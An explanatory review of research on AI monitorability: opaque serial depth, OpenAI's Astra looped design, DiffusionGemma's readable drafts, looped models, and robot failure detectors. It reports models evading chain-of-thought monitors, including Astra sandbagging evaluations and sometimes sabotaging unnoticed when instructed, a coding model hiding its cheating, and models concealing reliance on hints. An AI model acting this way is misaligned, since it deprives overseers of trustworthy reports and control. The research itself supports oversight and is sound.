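In the smallest model, 1B, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the bound on serial depth. The other four attend to the whole context and add 181 each when it is full. Reading the input token and choosing the output token add another 48. Doubling the context length adds only 8 to the total bound of more than 4,000, because the model combines information from earlier tokens by summing it, and doubling the number of terms in a sum adds only one round of addition.

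Calculations like these can take hours, so the paper also provides a program that does them in seconds. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the network's parts, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The paper concludes that such designs probably have lower depth, but much of this gap comes from the mixture-of-experts model having 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48.

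Opaque serial depth varies much more between model designs than between model sizes. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width of the model's internal state and $R$ is the number of hidden reasoning steps. The growth rates leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
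| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,R\,(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Depth of one pass, however many steps |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a hidden calculation can continue for as long as the text does. But the growth rate in the table is only an upper bound. Sheffield and colleagues note that Mamba, a popular recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent form that processes all tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

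In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer without choosing a token. If Gemma 3 27B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps and nobody could read the states, the bound on its opaque serial depth would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

A text diffusion model's opaque serial depth depends on whether its intermediate drafts count as readable. If they do, a model that writes an answer in 32 denoising steps has the depth of a single step. If they don't, the bound on its depth is 32 times higher.

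### Which states count as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or another model standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation by looking at the node. For example, a tester can secretly change the prompt and see whether a reader of the node notices. The tester can also ask the reader which steps led to a correct answer, or what the answer will be like. A harder test instructs the model to evade a monitor on tasks it can't do without written reasoning.

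The other way is to look at how training shaped the node. A node is more likely to be readable if training pushed it to imitate human text or to please human readers, and if other pressures were weak. The paper therefore rates the drafts of a text diffusion model as more likely to be readable than the chain of thought of a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for text that leads to correct answers, whether or not people can follow it. Diffusion training usually applies one denoising step at a time and compares the result with real text, so nothing pushes the model to fill its drafts with notes that only it can read.

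That ranking may not hold after reinforcement learning. Methods such as d1 and GDSD reward a diffusion model for the final answer it reaches after many steps, so training could favor drafts that help the model reach that answer even if they aren't useful to readers.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Under their rule, a node is readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce something people understand there, such as text, code or images. The developer must not have added outputs that pretraining gave no meaning to, such as invented tokens or continuous vectors. The developer also must not have changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

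Training also must not backpropagate through the node. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each number in a network to improve the final result. If it runs from later steps back through an intermediate state, training tunes that state for the later steps, and the state can lose any meaning it had for people. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't backpropagate through tokens, because choosing a token interrupts the calculation.

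Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. The two approaches agree on some designs and disagree on others:

| Intermediate state | Google DeepMind approach | Redwood approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought after reinforcement learning | Probably readable, but much more training could change this | Readable |
| Token-only drafts in text diffusion | Readable | Readable |
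| Weighted mixtures of several tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Depends on training | Not readable |

The disagreement over mixtures matters for diffusion because some models pass more than a draft from one denoising step to the next. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and masks, so their NLS depth stays low. DiffusionGemma also passes continuous vectors, a technique called self-conditioning, so Sheffield and colleagues classify its NLS depth as high. They do not count these vectors as readable, despite evidence that researchers can often decode them, because they expect decoding to work less well as models grow.

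Both groups have doubts about text diffusion even when the drafts contain only words. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, and they consider a stricter rule that would limit how much text a model could write per pass, allowing one sentence but not 10,000 tokens. They left this limit out of the main definition because they didn't expect it to make much difference.

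### What the figures leave out

A depth figure is only an upper bound, and it depends on the rules for building the circuit. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. They reduced the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 by combining operations and running more of them in parallel. Two developers' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same rules and put similar effort into finding a shallow circuit.

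Trivial calculations can also add a lot of depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a series of rescalings on a table of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. These rescalings add about 12,200 to its NLS depth, although they have no learned parameters and could not contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

Depth measures how long a hidden calculation could be, not whether the model uses that capacity. Vegesna and Dahal note in *Computational depth is all you need* (2026) that many layers of a typical transformer contribute very little to its predictions. Training can change how well a model uses its layers without changing the circuit, so a model can get better at reasoning without writing down its steps while its depth stays the same.

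NLS depth is also designed not to change with ordinary post-training. Even if reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, every token still counts as readable. Including legibility in the definition would give developers an incentive to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

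Depth is most useful for detecting a change of design. In open models, NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this trend implies that depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. A switch to continuous latent reasoning could multiply depth by a thousand at once, which would be large enough to detect despite differences in how depth is counted.

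Developers have commercial reasons to make such a change. Vegesna and Dahal observe that leading models have stayed near 100 layers since GPT-3 and argue for networks with ten million. They project that greater depth would make training about three times as efficient at the largest scales.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Depth became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, used recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, explains that such a model runs its internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. If the whole stack runs $k$ times, the opaque serial depth is $k$ times that of one run.

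According to Kahn, some experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes another part of the post, where Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

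If the statement uses depth in the same sense as Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it rules out the most worrying designs, such as a model that reasons for thousands of steps in continuous vectors. But it still allows a substantial increase, because two models that are each within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth can differ from each other by a factor of four. Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical rate, depth would take more than three years to double.

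The statement also doesn't define "computation graph". In an ordinary transformer, the opaque serial depth of the whole answer equals the depth of one token's calculation, but this isn't true of every looped design. In one published variant, early loops for a new token can read the results of late loops for previous tokens, so a hidden calculation can continue from token to token and get deeper as the text gets longer. A figure for a single token would not include this added depth. No public evidence shows that Astra works this way, but the statement rules it out only if OpenAI counted paths across the whole answer. Outsiders also can't check the comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published that model's architecture.

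OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument for written reasoning, since a model can do such tasks without writing much down.

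Researchers disagree about the cause. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, sees no evidence that looping is the cause and argues that a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. That could explain shorter reasoning, but not why Astra became better at controlling what it writes. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists three other causes: models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. The last could happen without any change in depth.

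An outside check would settle how much deeper Astra is. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report the depth of all their most capable general-purpose models, including those used only internally, and to let a third party verify the figures. The company could give each figure as a multiple of a named open model's depth, calculated the same way. The third party wouldn't need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false claims could be enough.

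## Can a text diffusion model's reasoning be read? The case of DiffusionGemma

Reading a model's written reasoning is the best-documented safety practice that largely carried over from autoregressive models to diffusion models. The evidence comes almost entirely from one model, Google's DiffusionGemma. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found it about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google built it from. Monitoring could have been harder, because much of what DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next is not text.

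### What the model carries between steps

DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google made it by turning Gemma 4 into a diffusion model, which took less than a tenth as many training tokens as Gemma 4 had needed. It kept Gemma 4's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

DiffusionGemma writes on a canvas of 256 positions that start out as random tokens. At each step, the network reads the whole canvas and gives every position $i$ a probability $p_i(v)$ for each of the 262,144 tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The sampler then draws a token for each position. Starting with the lowest-entropy positions, it keeps tokens until the combined entropy of their positions reaches about 0.1 nats, then replaces the rest with new random tokens. It selects again at every step, so it can drop a token it kept earlier.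 The process ends after 48 steps, or sooner if the average entropy is below 0.005 nats and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step.

If the canvas were all that survived a step, the network would lose its opinion about every position it was unsure of. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position:

$$s_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v.$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Suppose the network gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4. The canvas shows one of the two, or a random token, but the vector combines both embeddings in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who reads only the canvas can't see that the network still gives probability to both answers.

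The model freezes each finished canvas, adds it to the context and starts another. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, outputs in thinking mode average about 4,000 tokens over seven benchmarks, which is about 16 canvases.

### Two depths for one model

The vectors greatly affect opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can run between readable states. Engels and colleagues computed upper bounds on this depth for a context of 256,000 tokens, using the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published.

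| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so the typical depth would be about a third of the depth shown, still nearly ten times Gemma 4's. The absolute figures are also too high because the program counts a sorting operation that sends tokens to different parts of the network and then restores their order. This operation adds nothing to the reasoning. The ratios are more informative, though the sorting could distort them somewhat.

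### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

To decide between 1.1 and 28.6, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and checked whether the model still worked. At each position they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if the network gives "8" 70%, "9" 20% and "12" 5%, those three stay the same and every other token gets about 0.00002%. The even spread is nearly the same at every position, so only the kept tokens can carry information.

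They tried keeping either a fixed number of the most probable tokens or every token above a certain probability. DiffusionGemma matched its normal scores on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions with only the top 8 tokens, and also with only the tokens whose probability was above 0.03. At most 33 tokens can exceed that threshold, and usually far fewer do. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores.

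The model therefore doesn't need the rest of the vector for these tasks. But it could still be using the few kept tokens as a private code, so Engels and colleagues ran it on 800 prompts from real users, for the full 48 steps, and compared every kept token with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, a final token at or within ten places of its own position. With the 0.03 limit, more than 85% of the kept tokens were explained even in the first steps. This means that most of what the vectors contain is guesses about the text the model is about to write.

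The results with the top-8 limit were much less clear. Late in denoising, the network gives one token nearly all the probability, and the other seven are improbable and have no obvious relation to the text. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning there. The 0.03 limit is therefore better support for the figure of 1.1.

Even the 85% is somewhat uncertain. Commas and common words appear within ten places of almost any point in a text, so some matches must be coincidences. Comparing the kept tokens with the finished answer to a different prompt would show how many. The kept tokens also retain their exact probabilities, which could in principle carry information that a list of words would omit.

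The analysis also skipped positions that hold end-of-sequence padding. Some researchers suspect that diffusion models use padding as a scratchpad, because several of these models do better when they have more blank space than the answer needs. But the truncation experiment covered these positions, so their vectors could carry information between steps only through the same few tokens.

A follow-up study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, went further, keeping only the most likely token at each position. At first the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* documents the same loops in an earlier version of the model when it had too few denoising steps. The follow-up study then changed the sampler's settings to 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures (which make the draws more random) and an entropy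 limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Most of the loops disappeared, and the model performed well with one token per position. The losses under strict truncation therefore seem to come mainly from the sampler rather than from any reasoning that needs the full vector.

### Can a monitor predict what the model does?

Readable states are useful for safety only if they help an observer predict behaviour. Engels and colleagues tested this with a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues released publicly in 2025. In most of them, the tester changes the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to a science question. If the model's answer changes, a second language model, the monitor, has to work out from the response that the hint caused the change. Other evaluations use problems that require one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find the theorem in the reasoning.

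The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches times the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores. The monitor was given only the finished reasoning and answer, not the drafts or vectors, so a developer could apply the same monitor to either model.

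However, only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one of the two models hardly reacted to the changed prompt, and in the last one DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded datasets include the two closest to deliberate deception. One tests whether the model will answer wrongly on purpose when told it will be deleted if it shows dangerous knowledge. The other tests whether the model falsely reports having completed a task after a chart has been removed. Most of the six compared datasets involve hints and theorems in mathematics and science. The similar scores are therefore good evidence about ordinary reasoning, but very little about a model that is trying to hide something.

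### Reasoning out of order

DiffusionGemma also does things that an autoregressive model can't do. One is to settle the length of an answer before the content. When Engels and colleagues asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences, the first step already gave nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If $q_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length is

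$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_i(1-q_i).$$

As the number of sentences in the request varied, this estimate closely tracked the final length after one step and was almost exact two steps later.

The model can also correct an answer after working out the reasoning that follows it. One prompt in the technical report asks for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, with thinking turned off, writes −1, works through the calculation, gets −25 and adds a correction. DiffusionGemma's first draft also has −1, but its next draft has −15, and after five steps it settles on −25. The reader then sees the correct answer followed by its derivation, but neither of the two wrong guesses.

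The model doesn't always make such corrections. Sometimes it commits to an early answer before the reasoning has settled, especially when a new answer would have a different number of tokens and shift the rest of the text. At the third step on one question, the model gave roughly equal probability to two versions of the text, one with a one-digit answer and the other with a two-digit answer, offset by one position. It then chose the shorter version.

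In the most troubling example for monitoring, Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, but told the model to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma often solved this by writing the 3, using it to calculate the later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms were stable. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but never appears in the final text, so a monitor must read the drafts to see how the model reached its answer.

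Reading the drafts takes a lot of compute. A 4,000-token response with 12 steps per canvas produces 48,000 tokens of drafts, not counting the alternatives in the vectors. Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. They haven't yet tested whether the drafts make a monitor more accurate.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured how far out of order the model writes by recording when the sampler first kept each token in 600 responses. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 for no consistent order. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended instructions, but −0.04 for JSON, a rigid data format whose brackets and labels the model can place in any order. When they grouped the tokens of the mathematics answers into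 blocks, the correlation rose from 0.59 for blocks of 4 to 0.91 for blocks of 64. The model therefore writes more or less from beginning to end at the scale of a paragraph, and the disorder is mostly local. The sampler also dropped tokens it had already kept, 4,524 times in all, so a log of when each token was first kept is an incomplete record of how the text was written.

### Several candidates at once

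The Alignment Forum study tested whether the model ever calculates with the alternatives in its vectors or only stores them. The researchers told it to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it tended to write G and J. They then added some probability for H at the first position, keeping G the most likely letter. One step later, the model's choice for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. When they added several letters at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict.

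This is parallel computation on options that the canvas doesn't show, but it seems to be limited to simple operations. A shift along the alphabet is easy to apply to a mixture of letters because it moves every letter the same way. The researchers found no significant effect with multiplication or absolute values. Every candidate was also an ordinary letter that anyone could read from the probabilities.

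They had forced those candidates on the model, so they also looked for a case where it used a less likely option on its own. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model began with a phrase about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had almost no probability at first, but its probability grew over several steps. Deleting it from the vectors partway through could prevent the switch. This looks like a case of the model holding two sentences with different meanings at once, which Engels and colleagues had looked for without finding a convincing example. However, a reader with access to the probabilities would have seen both sentences.

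### Answers that come before their reasons

A diffusion model can fill in its answer first and then write reasoning to suit it, so the reasoning above an answer didn't necessarily produce it. The Alignment Forum study tested whether answers depended on the reasoning by replacing part of it with random tokens and measuring how often the answer changed. On some problems, mostly easy ones, the answer rarely changed, and the model had usually settled it before writing the reasoning. On problems where the answer often changed, the model settled it only after the reasoning was in place.

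An autoregressive model can also fix its answer early and generate a justification afterwards, but its text always appears in the same order. In DiffusionGemma, the order in which positions settle can vary, which gives a monitor a signal that has no direct equivalent in autoregressive text. If the answer is fixed at step 2 and the explanation at step 10, a developer has reason to doubt that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

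### How much the result owes to Gemma

DiffusionGemma learned to write and reason as an autoregressive model, and it can still generate text that way. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it scores 73.2% when generating by diffusion and 79.8% when generating one token at a time, compared with 82.3% for Gemma 4. Its reasoning may be readable mainly because Gemma 4's reasoning was readable.

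Evidence from the model's internal states supports this. The Alignment Forum study trained linear probes on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts, and most of them also worked on DiffusionGemma. The study also tested steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal states to push its text towards a quality such as happiness. Directions taken from Gemma 4 largely had the intended effect on DiffusionGemma, according to a judge that wasn't told which texts had been steered, even though the two models' internal states became less similar overall in the later layers. A developer who converts an autoregressive model to diffusion may therefore be able to keep many of its existing probes. But the probes were used on finished texts, and they could work less well on a half-denoised canvas full of random tokens.

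Nobody has run the same tests on a model that learned from scratch to pass vectors between steps. Engels and colleagues also note that DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which biases them towards readable content, and that a lot of reinforcement learning on final results could make the vectors more opaque.

Monitorability also depends on canvas size. Once a canvas is finished, its text no longer changes, so in a response of 16 canvases the model reasons from one canvas to the next much as an autoregressive model does. All the monitorability evaluations involved responses of many canvases. A problem that the model could solve within a single 256-token canvas would be a harder test, because all the reasoning would take place while the text was still changing. A future model with a canvas of several thousand tokens would reason this way most of the time.

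DiffusionGemma also writes less than Gemma 4. Its responses in thinking mode averaged 4,001 tokens, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4, and its reasoning was shorter on every monitorability evaluation. Google's final stage of training, which rewarded good answers while reducing the number of denoising steps, had almost halved the length of its output. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma matched Gemma 4 despite a probable disadvantage.

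Length may be a poor guide, though. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the autoregressive model GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. On science questions, a judge model's combined rating of the reasoning's completeness and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Rewarding the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. In a separate experiment, a coding model had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating after they trained the model with the same kind of reward, but only 3.9% after they rewarded longer reasoning instead, although the reasoning was almost the same length in both cases. The content of the reasoning evidently matters more than its length, so adjusting for word count can't correct DiffusionGemma's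 score.

### Looped language models

Looped models also repeat a calculation many times before producing text, but unlike DiffusionGemma, they don't turn their internal state into a mixture of tokens between rounds.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested two small open models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which can run with different numbers of loops. The weights stay the same, so any change in monitorability comes from the extra computation. In five of the eight tasks, the user supplies the correct answer as a guess, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning states that the model relied on it.

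The score accounts for how much the guess helped. If the guess raises the model's success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on it, so a monitor that flags half of them gets the maximum score. Unlike the score Engels and colleagues used, this one does not penalize false alarms, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Doubling the number of loops made some reasoning much harder to monitor, but only when the prompt told the model to conceal the guess. These are the largest declines for Ouro-1.4B:

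| Task | 4 loops (the default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed fairly steady. Across all the tests with concealment, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or reasoning length. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops explicitly wrote about how to reach the user's guess without appearing to rely on it. With eight loops, it gave the same answer but never mentioned the guess.

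A looped design alone does not make a model hard to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% when told to conceal the guess. Six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. These models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison is weaker than the one within the Ouro family.

Wang and colleagues found clear declines in the Ouro models only when the models were told to conceal their reasoning, and the evaluations that Engels and colleagues used on DiffusionGemma contain no such instructions. DiffusionGemma passed the ordinary test, but the looped models largely passed it too. DiffusionGemma's results therefore don't show that its token-based vectors protect it from the same decline. It is unknown whether it would still reveal its reasoning when told to hide it, particularly on a problem that fits in one canvas.

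## Robot policies: detecting failure and keeping exploration when actions are continuous

A robot that misunderstands its instructions usually keeps moving, so a warning has to come before it does damage. According to *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors, vision-language-action models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. For a language model, the obvious warning sign is uncertainty about the next token, but not every robot policy has an equivalent.

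OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs seven tokens for the robot's movement at each time step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but they encode a whole stretch of movement by its frequencies.

π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T instead attach a flow-based action head to a vision-language model. In π0, the head has about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters and plans up to 50 successive movements at once. It doesn't output a probability for any of them.

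### Uncertainty measures from language models

*SAFE* tested how well several uncertainty measures from language-model research predict failure. Some use token probabilities, such as the probability of the least likely token or the average entropy. Others measure the variation among ten movements sampled for the same observation.

The study compared these with its own detector, a small network that reads the policy's internal features just before the policy turns them into tokens or velocities. The detector is trained on attempts that are each labeled as a success or a failure. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while the other (an LSTM) processes the moments in sequence.

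The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, on simulated tasks that the detectors had not seen. STAC, which compares successive plans, comes from robotics.

| Measure | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0, LIBERO tasks | π0, SimplerEnv tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.538 | 0.694 | – | – |
| Average token entropy | 0.500 | 0.586 | – | – |
| Variance of ten movements | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.679 |
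| STAC | – | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 |
| Internal features, added scores | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 |
| Internal features, LSTM | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 |

OpenVLA provides exact token probabilities, but they predicted failure barely better than chance. A developer who replaces OpenVLA with a flow policy therefore loses only a weak failure signal.

Averaging token entropy over time may hide some of the information in it. If a robot's entropy is 0.5 nats for all but two steps of a 200-step task, and 2.5 nats for the two steps in which it closes the gripper, the average is only 0.52. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that researchers typically reduce entropy to such global statistics, and proposes ways of combining the values that reflect the timing and motion of the task. But averaging over time can't explain the results in *SAFE*, which used the highest score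 reached during each attempt.

Variance between sampled movements works for both designs, but drawing ten samples made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. The feature detector adds less than a millisecond, but it needs examples of failure. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 failures and 30 successes on each of 13 tasks.

Conformal prediction can turn a failure score into an alarm. It sets the threshold from the scores of successful attempts so that at most a chosen share of new successes trigger a false alarm. This guarantee assumes the new attempts resemble the old ones. On an unfamiliar task, where a warning matters most, the false-alarm rate could exceed that share.

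### Token scores for a policy without action tokens

In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) report token scores for π0 even though the model doesn't produce action tokens. They recorded 600 attempts at simulated tasks with everyday objects, 259 of which failed. Four token scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.66. Measures of how unsteadily the commanded movements changed reached 0.88.

Their own detector reached 0.92. It takes the action head's internal state $z$ at the first denoising step and measures its distance from the states in successful attempts:

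$$U=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the normal states. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal states vary little. For example, a shift of 2 counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 2, and as 4 where it is 0.5.

The token scores follow definitions in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025). For π0, Valle and colleagues compute them from the language model inside the policy, which still has an output layer for choosing words. They use its probabilities for five tokens from a vocabulary of 257,152. By their own description, π0's action head starts from random noise, so the diffusion process has no earlier action to refine. They nevertheless describe the five tokens as the action before refinement.

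The scores therefore measure the predictability of text that the robot never writes, so their poor results on π0 don't show that its uncertainty about movements is uninformative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) found a similar contrast in SmolVLA, another flow policy. The entropy of its language tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with failure rates across tasks, compared with 0.71 for a measure based on the flow.

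The pattern was reversed for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a deterministic head that outputs continuous movements. The token scores had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83, while the unsteadiness measures had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.51. These token scores can't be the probabilities of the robot's movements either. They might still predict failure because a confusing scene affects both the language model and the movements. Only 26 of the 600 attempts failed, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05.

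How well a detector works also depends on the tasks. In a second experiment with π0, Lyu, Chen and Beksi compared their detector with those from *SAFE* on four collections of tasks. Their detector scored 0.965 on new tasks with everyday objects, but every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on LIBERO-Spatial, which tests spatial relations.

### Why an unusual scene is a poor predictor of failure

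An alarm that checks only whether the camera images are unusual would be simpler, but it can raise false alarms because a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well. Likelihood alarms can also misjudge which images are unusual.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested π0.5, the successor to π0, on scenes changed in controlled ways. When they changed the appearance of objects in one collection of tasks, the policy still succeeded in 489 of 500 attempts (97.8%), so an alarm that went off whenever an object looked different would have been wrong in those 489. When they moved the objects in a collection of longer tasks, the policy succeeded 11% of the time. In one failure from another collection, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been during training.

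Detectors that look for unfamiliar internal features have the same difficulty. Lee and Har tested two on twelve collections of changed tasks, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 for one and from 0.36 to 0.95 for the other. In experiments by Römer and colleagues, two detectors of unusual observations cleared only 58% and 54% of successful attempts, compared with 81% for the team's own flow-based measure.

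Novelty can still be a good warning of failure when a robot has a single task and a fixed workspace, because a scene can then be new in fewer harmless ways. Lee and Har trained a real robot to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. A novelty detector scored 0.948, the best result in that test.

### Measuring uncertainty in the flow

A policy may vary its movements because several would work, such as gripping a cup from the left or the right (aleatoric uncertainty), or because it has never learned what to do (epistemic uncertainty). Drawing several movements from one policy mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so several newer methods try to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

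Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice, with the training data in a different order each time, and measure how much the two copies disagree. With $t=1$ for pure noise and $t=0$ for the finished movement, they proved that the KL divergence between the copies' movements is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_1}\left[\lVert v_1(x_t,t)-v_2(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]dt,$$

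where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two velocity fields. This is the path divergence under the memoryless noise schedule that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived for image models, for which path and output divergence are equal. The robot doesn't need to use a random sampler, because a deterministic one passes through the same distribution of states. The formula is exact for ideal velocity fields and approximate for trained networks.

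The method's balanced accuracy averaged 72% across two simulated settings and a real robot, compared with 64% for the next best method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On the real robot, running two copies increased decision time by 53%. Replacing the second copy with a randomly perturbed version of the first cut that increase to 17%, but lowered balanced accuracy on the robot from 73% to 68%.

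Lee and Har rely entirely on such perturbations. They change selected weight matrices in the vision-language part of the policy:

$$W'=W+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,AB^{\top},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the matrix, $A$ and $B$ are narrow random matrices, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. All versions of the policy start from the same noise, so any difference between their movements comes from the weights. With five versions, including the original, the average AUROC on the twelve collections was 0.866. Drawing five movements from the unchanged policy gave 0.814, and perturbation did better on every collection.

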